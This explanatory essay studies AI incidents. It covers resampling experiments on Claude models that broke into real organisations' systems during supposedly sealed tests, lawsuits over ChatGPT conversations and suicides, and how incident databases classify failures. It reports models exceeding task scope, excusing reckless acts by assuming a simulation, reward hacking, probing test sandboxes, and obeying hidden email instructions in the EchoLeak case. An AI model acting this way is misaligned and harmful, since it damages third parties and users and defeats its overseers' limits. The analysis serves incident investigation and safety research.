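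The model did not go out of bounds only when it thought everything was simulated, or that second figure should have fallen sharply. In the re-runs with clues to reality, it said the target might be real about 88% of the time. Even if it went out of bounds in all the others, it must also have done so after acknowledging that possibility in about a third of all the re-runs with clues. In one, it wrote that the repository looked real "or a very complete simulation" and that it was proceeding regardless.

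Another edit makes it unlikely that the model didn't care whether the system was real. The researchers inserted a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet and was not a replica. Mythos 5 then never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of the re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So its belief about whether the system was real did affect its actions once the evidence left no room for doubt. When there was room for doubt, any remaining possibility of a simulation seems to have been enough for it to continue. This fits biased reasoning better than an honest mistake or complete indifference.

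Anthropic suspected that the model also kept going because it had already started. To test this, the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many steps the model took between the reminder and the harmful action.

| Steps between the reminder and the action | Re-runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
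| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The same sentence was more than twice as effective when it was the last thing the model had read. One of the repairs Anthropic proposed in July was clear instructions about scope, which it thought would probably have kept Claude off the internet. An instruction at the start of a run of nearly 1,900 actions might still have worked, even though the reminder lost over half its effect in three steps, because it might have prevented the model from forming its plan. The re-runs began after the model was already committed to that plan, so only complete runs with and without the instruction could test this.

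### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

The July explanation fits Opus 4.7 badly, because the model said that its target was real 89% of the time when the researchers interrupted the run to ask. It also said 75% of the time that it had authorisation, apparently because it could reach the company from the test network and the name matched. When they asked who had granted this authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. It questioned its authorisation without being asked in only 1.5% of re-runs.

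If the model misjudged whether it had permission, but not whether the situation was real, then evidence about permission should change its behaviour and more evidence that the situation was real should not. To test the effect of more evidence that the situation was real, Anthropic added a registration record showing that the company was years old. To test the effect of evidence about permission, it added either a notice on the company's system denying access or a more forceful note from the test's operator.

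| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Altered data, scanned the system or tried to bypass its protections | Any action against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Registration record | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| Notice denying access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Operator's note | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are consistent with 48 re-runs in each condition. If that was the number, the registration record changed the total from 33 re-runs to 32, and the notice changed it to 11. The effect of the notice is very unlikely to be chance. The result for the record is less conclusive, because with 48 re-runs the record could have had a real effect of almost 20 percentage points in either direction and still produced a difference this small. But the result agrees with what the model wrote about its target, which makes a large effect less likely.

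The notice also prevented the worst actions better than the table's last column suggests. It reduced the total by two thirds, while the number of re-runs with the more intrusive actions fell from ten to one. The operator's note stopped all of these actions, but it differed from the notice in its wording, source and place in the conversation, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

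Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 both attacked a real organisation during a test that should have been sealed. The experiments suggest that the two models would have needed different corrections, although in July a false belief seemed a natural explanation for both failures. If a company had only made its tests more obviously real or more obviously fake, Opus 4.7 might have behaved the same way.

### The model that stopped

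The internal research model was the only one that stopped because it recognised a real company. In July, Anthropic found this encouraging and wrote that the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding better, since this model was the most recent of the three it was then discussing. It also warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

The warning was justified. When Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had stopped and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped again in only 5.5% of re-runs, so the original outcome had been lucky. In the original transcript, the model noticed a real company's name, declared it out of scope and withdrew. An investigator with only that transcript could reasonably have concluded that noticing the name was enough to make the model stop.

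Even a low chance of stopping may add up over a long attack. If each stretch of ten actions has an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the chance that it ends within 100 actions is 1 − 0.945¹⁰, or 43%, and within 400 actions it is about 90%. But if the outcomes are strongly correlated, because a model that has found a reason to ignore one warning will find a reason to ignore the next, the attack might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth, but longer re-runs could help to settle it.

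The company's name did seem to matter. When the researchers replaced it with a fictitious one, or made other details look fake, the model never stopped. They also wrote the beginning of the model's next piece of reasoning for it. The model always stopped when this opening said the situation was real, never stopped when it said the situation was simulated, and stopped 14% of the time when it was neutral. The neutral opening works like a placebo. Adding any opening may have raised the rate from 5.5% to 14%, so the fairest measure of the effect of saying the situation was real is the rise from 14% to 100%.

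This model put more effort than Mythos 5 into finding out where it was, using roughly 50,000 tokens and running tests, some of which gave misleading results. It then wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. In re-runs of this period it reached the same kind of conclusion 75% of the time, so the error was typical of the model in that situation, unlike its later decision to stop.

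In the most practical experiment, Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason why a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. When Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it discovered that its target was gone, it ended the task within four turns in every re-run. When Anthropic restarted it during its later deliberation about whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns in only 40% of re-runs.

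So the lack of an exit probably contributed to this intrusion, and the timing mattered again. The Opus 4.6 incident supports the same conclusion. When that model realised its target was unreachable, it tried to give up, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run. Anthropic hasn't resampled that transcript, but it seems very unlikely that the intrusion would have happened if the first attempt had worked.

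### Other models at the same points

Anthropic also reran the critical moments in these transcripts with different Claude models, letting each take one turn. In the Mythos 5 transcript, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, compared with about 85% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and 100% for Opus 5. In the Opus 4.7 transcript, Opus 4.7 held back about 17% of the time and Mythos 5.1 about 82%. In the internal model's transcript, however, Opus 5 almost never held back.

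The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models that produced the transcripts. Anthropic chose these moments because a model had failed at them, so they are likely to be situations where that model is unusually weak. Opus 5 may have weaknesses that these transcripts don't test. A newer model also starts with a record of actions that it might never have taken. Researchers have to let it work from the beginning to find out how often it would get into such a position by itself.

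### Rare overall and likely under the right conditions

Anthropic therefore built a simulated version of the tests, in which the only solution lay outside the stated scope. An AI auditor simulated the environment. The researchers counted a run as a failure if the model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 failed in 82% of 150 runs. Opus 5 failed in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

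A failure can be this likely under certain conditions and still be very rare overall. Suppose a company runs a model a million times, and 50 of those runs combine open internet access, a task with no permitted solution and unclear limits. If the model fails in 82% of those 50 runs and in no others, it will fail 41 times, or about once in 24,000 runs. This is close to the rate in Anthropic's first search. A model that failed in only 1% of such runs would have the same overall rate if 4,100 of the million runs met these conditions. The overall rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a model is well behaved or has rarely been in the conditions that make it likely to fail.

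For Mythos 5, these conditions nearly meet even Hempel's demand that an explanation show the event was to be expected. They don't for Opus 5, because 31% is not a high probability. But the test helps us understand both models about equally well, which seems to support Jeffrey's side of that argument.

The 82% is still a poor estimate of what Mythos 5 would do in deployment. The auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour and adapts when the model resists, so a fixed test would probably give lower rates. No one knows how often ordinary use combines an impossible task with doubtful permission, so a deployment rate calculated from the 82% would depend mostly on a guess about that frequency.

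The models were also right about the simulation this time. In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 described the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest it accepted the infrastructure as real but took the people or organisations for bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only when they said that the environment was simulated. The models might behave much better on the real internet if they recognised signs of artificiality that would be missing there, but the results are more worrying if they would still conclude that it was simulated, as Mythos 5 did in the real incident. The 21% from UK AISI doesn't have this problem, but it comes from a different challenge and only 43 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 11% and 35%.

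Customers' runs also have protections that the tests lacked. Anthropic found that the filters shipped with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A second safeguard, which reviews Claude Code's actions before they happen, would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's, perhaps because that run looked like a normal exercise. These safeguards reduce the chance of harm but don't change what the model is inclined to do.

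### The search for a cause in training

Changing a transcript can reveal what triggers a model's behaviour, but it can't reveal how training contributed, because every re-run uses a model with the same training. To find out why Mythos 5 tended to reason this way, Anthropic examined the model's training records and compared it with other models, but found no single root cause.

The simplest possibility was that training had rewarded biased reasoning. If so, such reasoning should have become more common as training went on. A classifier found mild forms of it in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0% late. In one such form, a model decides that it may break a rule because the automated tests won't check for it. The falling rate is evidence against a strong and consistent reward for biased reasoning, although the mild forms may have little to do with the real incident.

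Anthropic did find something more specific in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, where the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it by saying the website or application was simulated. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card. These episodes were concentrated in a group of tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, and flaws in some of those tasks had made the intended solution unavailable. The model was right that the websites and applications were simulated, so the episodes may have taught it a conclusion that is false on the internet. But this behaviour became less common during training, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it caused the incident.

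The best evidence concerns training tasks that Anthropic left out of the released version of Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model. The first was trained with early forms of tasks designed to teach it to respect limits. In one kind, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model is rewarded only for accepting failure. The second version's training omitted these tasks and added a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. This version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers removing the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

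The two versions differed in two ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the missing tasks. A penalty for asking questions could plausibly also make a model less likely to check whether it has permission. Anthropic later ran a cleaner experiment, in which it resumed Mythos 5's training from a midway point with a wider range of these tasks. It then measured biased reasoning in simulated scenarios on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The average was about 5.2 at the midway point, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version trained on the wider range of tasks.

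This is good evidence that such training reduces biased reasoning. It is less clear that the training would have prevented the intrusions, because across models the biased-reasoning score is a poor predictor of harmful behaviour in the simulated capture-the-flag test.

| Model | Average biased-reasoning score | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | about 4.6 | 22% |
| Opus 4.8 | about 4.6 | 39% |
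| Mythos 5 | about 4 | 82% |
| Opus 5 | about 1.7 | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | about 1.6 | 33% |

Mythos 5 had a slightly better score than Opus 4.7 but did severe harm almost four times as often, so something besides biased reasoning must explain the difference. Mythos 5 might be more reckless, or it might be more capable of carrying out attacks. The models differ in too many ways to tell from the table which explanation is right.

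In a related test, models can finish a task only by probing or breaking out of a simulated test environment. Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in none, and Sonnet 4.6, an older model, in 70%, so Mythos 5 was not an outlier on every measure. Anthropic suspects that the models differ mainly because of reward hacking. The model that Anthropic deliberately trained to reward hack attacked the simulated Hugging Face when the production models didn't, so this kind of training can produce severe misbehaviour. But that result doesn't show how much reward hacking in Mythos 5's own training contributed to the real intrusion. In April 2026, Anthropic had flagged more than 10% of its training environments for various faults, but it hasn't compared Mythos 5 with a copy trained without those environments.

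### The outside investigation

Nearly everything known about these experiments comes from Anthropic, which trained the models, chose the edits and used its own models to judge most of the results. In September, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate all four incidents independently, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the intrusions. The initial agreement was for eight weeks, with an option to extend. As of 23 November 2026, METR's list of updates included no report on the incidents, but the list is incomplete and also omits METR's August report on OpenAI.

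METR published a related review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it relied solely on a risk report that Anthropic had written in August. The reviewers had no access to the transcripts under the new agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The review is therefore not a check on the resampling experiments.

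The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of this kind to establish whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, and whether a developer's planned fixes would reliably address the cause. METR says this requires investigators to run the models themselves and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. The discarded version of Mythos 5 would be an obvious place to start. Anthropic hasn't reported how often that version does severe harm in the simulated capture-the-flag test. A rate well below 82% would be much stronger evidence that the choice between the two versions mattered.

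## Lawsuits over long ChatGPT conversations: from a raised risk to the cause of one death

Anthropic's researchers could restart a model from the middle of a failed run, change one thing and count what it did next. Nobody can do that with a person, which limits what anyone can prove in the growing number of lawsuits in which families allege that conversations with ChatGPT, many of them long, led to a relative's suicide. The courts will have to decide whether conversations that may have raised the risk of suicide also caused a particular death.

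The best-known suit is Raine v. OpenAI. Matthew and Maria Raine filed it in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, four months after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. Others followed, and in February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve of them in a single proceeding, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises a motion that describes eight of the cases, five of which include wrongful-death claims.

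By 1 December 2026 the proceeding had grown to 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides still disagreed about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can rely on strict liability, under which a company may have to pay for harm from a defect even if it was not careless. They have to prove causation either way, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) expects causation to decide the negligence and wrongful-death claims.

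Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. A suit in state court concerns her death, and a suit in federal court concerns his. Daily Journal (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let the federal suit continue alongside the state one. Each suit needs its own answer about causation, because the same ChatGPT conversations could have contributed to one death but not the other.

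*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also filed suits on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. A state can generally win a case about misleading claims without proving that the product caused any particular death, so these suits may avoid the hardest question in the families' cases.

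### Two accounts of one death

The Raines' case is mainly about how OpenAI designed ChatGPT. They accuse the company of putting engagement ahead of safety, and the Los Angeles Times (2025) quotes their allegation that ChatGPT was "drawing him away from his real-life support system". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they also allege the company uses technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm.

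In October 2025 the family amended the complaint. Ostrovsky (2025) reports that they now accuse OpenAI of relaxing its safeguards in the months before Adam's death, and that they allege intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference. Part of this allegation is easy to test, because if OpenAI changed its rules on a known date, its records should show whether ChatGPT's answers to similar messages got worse afterwards.

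OpenAI replied in November that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to Claims Journal (2025), the company said Adam had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had described asking people for help and being ignored. Futurism quotes a passage in which OpenAI attributes the harm, at least in part, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

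OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. Selective quotation is a problem here for the same reason that a collection of failed runs is. But even the full transcripts would record what ChatGPT wrote, not what effect it had.

OpenAI's main arguments, that Adam had long-standing risk factors and that he broke the terms of use, don't settle whether ChatGPT helped cause his death. A person with such risk factors is more likely to die whatever ChatGPT does, but may also be easier for it to harm. Whether Adam broke the terms affects who should bear responsibility, but if different answers would have prevented his death, the answers he got were among its causes either way.

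The plaintiffs don't all make the same causal claim. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. According to Focal News, his family alleges that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and that it introduced dark philosophical ideas without prompting. The family is claiming that ChatGPT created a risk, whereas OpenAI's account of Adam Raine implies that ChatGPT could at most have affected a risk he already had. Evidence about each boy from before he used ChatGPT is therefore important, but it would support different conclusions in the two cases.

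### Safeguards that weaken as a conversation grows

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". OpenAI said that ChatGPT may at first refer someone who expresses suicidal intent to professional help, as it is trained to do, but that after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

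If safeguards weaken in the way OpenAI describes, a very long series of chats could contain the 100 referrals, all of them good, and still end badly. Comparing the early messages with the late ones would be much more informative than the total number of referrals.

OpenAI did not say how often safeguards failed in long conversations. That October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a set of long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail on them. Reliability is partly a matter of judgement, and clinicians rating responses to mental health conversations agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

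The newest figures come from OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026). It reports that another set of updates improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm. Where the signs of risk were spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model.

OpenAI doesn't give the baseline for these percentages. If the first is a relative increase, the earlier rate of safe responses was at most 67%, because otherwise the new rate would exceed 100%. That is far below the 95% OpenAI had reported seven months before. The most likely reason is that the new test was harder, in which case the two figures can't be compared to show a trend. Both tests also used deliberately difficult cases, so neither gives a failure rate for ordinary use. OpenAI also doesn't state how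 many times more likely a failure is in a long conversation than in a short one.

Some outside evidence comes from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, which tested four popular chatbots together with a Stanford psychiatry lab. In November 2025 it reported that the chatbots handled explicit statements of distress fairly well in short exchanges but did much worse in long ones resembling teenagers' real conversations. But the signs of distress in the long conversations were often subtler, so length may not have been the only reason for the difference.

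### Deaths that would have happened anyway

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, which makes this about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI warns that the estimate may change, and that a system for detecting something so rare will flag some people who are not at risk.

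A death that follows such a conversation is weak evidence by itself that ChatGPT caused it, as a rough calculation shows. Worldwide, about 9 in 100,000 people die by suicide each year. If 800 million users died at that rate, and ChatGPT had no effect on any of them, about 72,000 would die each year, or 1,400 a week. (The true figure could be quite different, since ChatGPT's users are not typical of the world in age or country.) Some of them would have talked to ChatGPT about how they felt, because people in distress often look for somebody to talk to. If even 1 in 10,000 of the 1.2 million users whose conversations showed explicit warning signs died within a month regardless of what ChatGPT wrote, 120 deaths would follow such conversations.

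These numbers don't rule out that ChatGPT has contributed to some deaths. A 1% increase would mean 720 more deaths a year but would be very hard to see in national statistics, which often change by more than that from year to year. A similar number of prevented deaths would be just as hard to see. The lawsuits can't provide a rate either, because they come only from people who knew about the conversations and decided to sue.

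### General and specific causation

Courts usually divide causation into two questions. General causation is whether a product can cause a certain kind of harm, and specific causation is whether it caused this plaintiff's harm. In a case about a drug, for example, epidemiologists might show that the drug causes heart attacks, but the plaintiff would still have to show that it caused the heart attack in question. In most civil cases the standard of proof is "more likely than not", meaning a probability above 50%.

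The basic legal test for specific causation is the "but for" test, under which the defendant's conduct caused the harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. The test gives a strange result when either of two causes would have been enough alone. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, neither counts as a cause, because the house would have burned down without it.

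California therefore uses a "substantial factor" test. Judges tell juries that a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. In most cases the judge adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, so the jury must still apply the "but for" test.

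So the Raines don't have to show that ChatGPT was the only cause of Adam's death, or even the main one, and OpenAI can't win on causation just by listing other causes. But if the jury believes that Adam would have died at about the same time anyway, the family will probably lose. Even where the "but for" test is met, a court can still rule against the plaintiffs, because courts have often treated a suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of legal responsibility.

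### Why a doubled risk can mean "more likely than not"

Some courts have also used a risk ratio to decide specific causation. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow (1995), a federal appeals court applied California law to claims that the morning-sickness drug Bendectin had caused birth defects. It held that the plaintiffs had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk.

The rule follows from treating the attributable fraction, (RR − 1)/RR, as the probability that the exposure caused one exposed person's harm. "More likely than not" then requires

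(RR − 1)/RR > 1/2.

Multiplying both sides by RR gives RR − 1 > RR/2, so RR > 2. Half of the deaths among exposed people are excess deaths if the ratio is 2, and two thirds are if it is 3.

Nobody has published a risk ratio for ChatGPT conversations and suicide, so this example is invented. Suppose researchers follow 1.2 million people for a year after they tell ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. Some have short conversations and others have very long ones. The researchers also know who was in a severe crisis at the start.

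| | Deaths after short conversations | Deaths after long conversations | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe crisis at the start | 60 of 200,000 | 72 of 160,000 | 1.5 |
| Milder distress at the start | 40 of 800,000 | 3 of 40,000 | 1.5 |
| Everyone | 100 of 1,000,000 | 75 of 200,000 | 3.75 |

Most of the association between long conversations and death exists because people in a severe crisis were more likely to have long conversations. Within each group the ratio is 1.5, compared with 3.75 overall. At the rates for short conversations, 50 of the 200,000 people who had long ones would have died. Since 75 died, 25 deaths are in excess and the attributable fraction is 33%. A court that followed the rule would therefore find for the company. The overall ratio would instead give an attributable fraction of 73%, which would easily satisfy the rule.

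The example uses people's condition at the start because long conversations might themselves bring on a crisis. Adjusting for a crisis that the conversations caused would hide part of their harm, just as adjusting for blood pressure would hide part of alcohol's effect on the risk of stroke.

### When the ratio is below 2

Even if 1.5 is the true causal ratio, we can't conclude that long conversations probably had nothing to do with a given death. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins showed that the attributable fraction can understate an exposure's role, and they applied the point to the courts. In the subtitle of a 1999 article, Greenland called the doubling rule "a methodologic error that has become a social problem".

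They object that the excess counts only deaths that would not otherwise have happened during the study. In the example, 50 of the 75 people would have died within the year anyway. But suppose 20 of those 50 died months earlier because of their conversations. In law, bringing a death forward normally counts as causing it. The conversations would then have contributed to 45 of the 75 deaths, or 60%, although the yearly totals would be the same. Epidemiologists can't tell from such totals how many deaths an exposure brought forward. They need either detailed data on timing or a well-supported account of how the exposure works, and even those may not be enough.

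The computer scientist Judea Pearl approached the question through what he calls the probability of necessity, or PN. This is the probability that a person who was exposed and died would have survived without the exposure. It is the "but for" test stated as a probability. If p₁ and p₀ are the risks with and without the exposure, and there is no confounding, then

max(0, 1 − 1/RR) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀)/p₁).

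When RR is above 1, the lower bound is the attributable fraction. For a rare outcome, the upper bound is 1, because the people who would have survived without exposure always outnumber those who died. In the example, PN is therefore between 33% and 100%, and data on more people would not narrow that range.

The range is so wide because the totals show only the net effect. If long conversations never prevented a death, PN would be exactly 33%. But if they prevented 20 of the 50 deaths that would otherwise have happened and caused 45 others, the total would still be 75, and PN would be 45/75, or 60%. The more deaths long conversations prevent, the more of the remaining deaths they must have caused to produce the same ratio. So OpenAI can't both emphasise how many people ChatGPT helps and rely on a ratio below 2 to show that it probably didn't cause a death.

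A ratio above 2 without confounding therefore shows that the exposure was probably necessary for a death picked at random from the exposed group, but a ratio below 2 doesn't show that the exposure was probably unnecessary.

Jin Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, also derived bounds that hold when people choose their own exposure. Write P(D) for the share of the whole population that dies, P(D₀) for the share that would die if nobody were exposed, and E for being exposed. Then PN is at least

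[P(D) − P(D₀)] / P(E and D)

and at most

[1 − P(D₀) − P(not E and not D)] / P(E and D),

with both limited to the range from 0 to 1. Researchers can estimate P(D₀) from an experiment and the other quantities from ordinary use.

In their invented example, an experiment finds that 16 in 1,000 people die with a drug and 14 in 1,000 die without it, a ratio of only 1.14. In ordinary life, half the population chooses to take the drug, and it looks protective, because 2 in 1,000 takers die compared with 28 in 1,000 non-takers. But in a population of 2,000, those 28 deaths among non-takers amount to 14 per 1,000 people, which is the entire death rate that the experiment predicts if nobody takes the drug. So no taker would have died without it, and PN is 100%. Real data would rarely be so neat. But people do choose how long to talk to ChatGPT, so we might learn more from an experiment combined with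 records of ordinary use than from either alone.

### What would connect length to harm

The claim that long conversations cause deaths has two parts, and researchers could test them separately. The first is that length makes ChatGPT's answers worse. OpenAI could send the same message after 5, 50 and 500 earlier ones, vary what the earlier messages are about, and count the unsafe answers in each condition. The test would put no one at risk, and it would show whether length matters by itself or only because long conversations contain more distress.

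The second part, that worse answers lead to more deaths, is much harder to test. A simple comparison of long and short conversations would be confounded by severity, as in the example, and a worsening crisis may itself make a conversation longer. Researchers could compare each person's conversations just before a crisis with the same person's earlier ones. That would control for differences between people, but not for changes in their illness.

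An experiment would be better. Deliberately withholding a safeguard that probably works would be hard to defend, but companies often introduce changes gradually, and OpenAI could choose at random who gets a new safeguard first. If 1 in 10,000 people in the better-protected group would die over the study period, researchers would need roughly 800,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a risk ratio of 1.5. OpenAI's estimate implies that more than 800,000 people show signs of suicidal intent in a typical week, so filling both groups would take somewhat longer than a week. The main obstacle is finding out who later died, which would require linking private conversations to death records in many countries.

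Such an experiment would measure the effect of only one safeguard, and the result might not apply to others, such as limiting the length of conversations or bringing in a person. The families' lawyers would also have to show which safeguard OpenAI should have used.

Evidence about one death has to come from other sources. A transcript can show when the safeguards failed and what the person wrote next. OpenAI, or an expert with access to the model, could also resample ChatGPT's answers at the disputed points, both with the original safeguards and with the ones the family thinks it should have had. If the model gave the harmful answer in 90% of re-runs with the original safeguards and 2% with the family's version, that would be strong evidence that OpenAI's choice of safeguards affected the conversation.

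Evidence that ChatGPT would have answered differently would still not show that the person would have lived. The person would have replied differently to a different answer, so the rest of the stored conversation does not show what would have happened. Medical records, accounts from people who knew them, and anything they wrote about why they kept returning to ChatGPT could help a jury judge whether the person would have lived. Population studies could at best provide a starting probability, which this other evidence might raise or lower considerably.

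## Incident records and outside investigations: failures counted without the uneventful runs

AI failures can become public through lawsuits, news reports, and companies' own disclosures. These sources almost never cover the runs that went well. The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by a nonprofit, collects articles and other public reports about harm from AI systems. Its editors classify each incident by features such as the industry, the type of harm, and whether it happened during development or after release.

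Public reports seldom give the technical cause of a failure. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, proposed a way to infer it:

1. Read the reports and identify what the system was for, such as translation or face recognition. This is nearly always clear.
2. Look up earlier incidents involving systems with the same purpose, and use them and expert knowledge to infer what technology this system probably used.
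3. Look up earlier incidents involving that technology, and infer the likely causes of the failure in the same way.

Annotators mark every label as "known" or "potential". In a first trial on 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time, 51% of the labels were "potential". The share was probably higher for causes, because the total includes labels for purpose, which are easy to assign. The published averages imply about 304 labels, of which about 49 were for purpose. If the annotators marked all of those "known", they marked only about 39% of the labels for technologies and causes "known".

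The procedure is also somewhat circular. If most earlier face recognition failures are labeled "distributional bias", meaning roughly that the training data represented some groups badly, an annotator has a reason to label the next one the same way. The label may then become more common in the database without any new evidence about causes. Pittaras and McGregor reduce this risk by asking annotators to link each label to a passage in the reports and explain their reasoning, so others can at least see which labels are guesses.

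### What a collection of failures can't show

Even with perfect labels, we could not tell from failures alone which conditions are risk factors. Suppose a database contains 500 failures by AI agents, and the agent had internet access in 400 of them (80%). As with the impossible tasks, the risk ratio depends on how common internet access is among all runs.

| Share of all runs with internet access | Risk ratio for internet access |
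|---|---|
| 40% | 6 |
| 80% | 1 |
| 95% | 0.21 |

Collecting 50,000 failures instead of 500 would make the 80% more precise but would not help to choose between the rows.

A collection of failures can also make unrelated conditions look connected. Suppose that 10% of a million runs have an ambiguous task and, independently, 10% have a faulty tool. A run with either or both problems has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and other runs never fail.

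| | Runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous task only | 90,000 | 90 |
| Faulty tool only | 90,000 | 90 |
| Both | 10,000 | 10 |
| Neither | 810,000 | 0 |

Only 10% of the failures with a faulty tool also had an ambiguous task, while every failure without a faulty tool had one. Someone who studied only the 190 failures might conclude that faulty tools tend to come with clear tasks, although the two conditions are unrelated. The pattern appears because the collection includes only runs that had at least one of the two problems.

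Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, observe that people rarely record exposure, meaning how much a system was used while the failures were occurring. Incident counts without exposure are not rates, so they use incident reports to classify causes but decline to calculate rates from them.

Exposure can be hard to define for agents. Suppose one company's agent causes 10 incidents in a million runs of about 10 tool calls each, and another's causes 10 in 100,000 runs of about 200 tool calls each. The second agent has ten times as many incidents per run but half as many per tool call. The better measure depends on whether the danger comes from starting a task or from each action the agent takes. Pan and colleagues want registries to publish figures such as the number of systems in use, hours of work and tool calls, which would allow both comparisons.

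Newer records of agents' behaviour have the same gap. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* publishes what it considers notable instances of agent activity on the public internet. In May 2026, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI deliberately acted against their users' intentions. These collections are good evidence that such behaviour occurs at several companies, but they can't show which company's agents are worst. A company that searches its logs carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't.

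### Sorting the factors in an agent incident

AIID's labels are coarse mainly because its editors have only public information. AIID lists "distributional bias" as the cause of a Korean chatbot's insults to minority groups, but an investigator with more information might learn, for example, that the instructions given to human raters had biased the training. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) make this criticism in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* and propose a framework with three categories of factor, based on what investigators would need to see.

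| Category | What it covers | Especially useful information |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data, training methods, the system prompt, and the software around the model | System prompts, logs from each component, documentation, records of changes |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, and the information available to the agent | Users' prompts, web pages and other outside text, tool versions and errors |
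| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The model's written reasoning, its answers and its actions |

Ezell and colleagues describe a chain in which system and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, the step closest to the harm. They use "cognitive" only for flaws visible in the agent's behaviour and do not assume that agents think as people do.

Their worked example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the problem and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that the software around the model had failed to filter the email or block the harmful output (system), and that the attacker could place instructions in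 an inbox Copilot could read (contextual). They could not tell whether Copilot mistook the instructions for the user's request or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway (cognitive).

The right repair depends on that last difference, because marking outside text more clearly might help a model that confuses it with the user's request but would do little for a model that already distinguishes the two. Ezell and colleagues would ask Microsoft for the logs, the model's reasoning, and the documentation of its defences before and after the fix.

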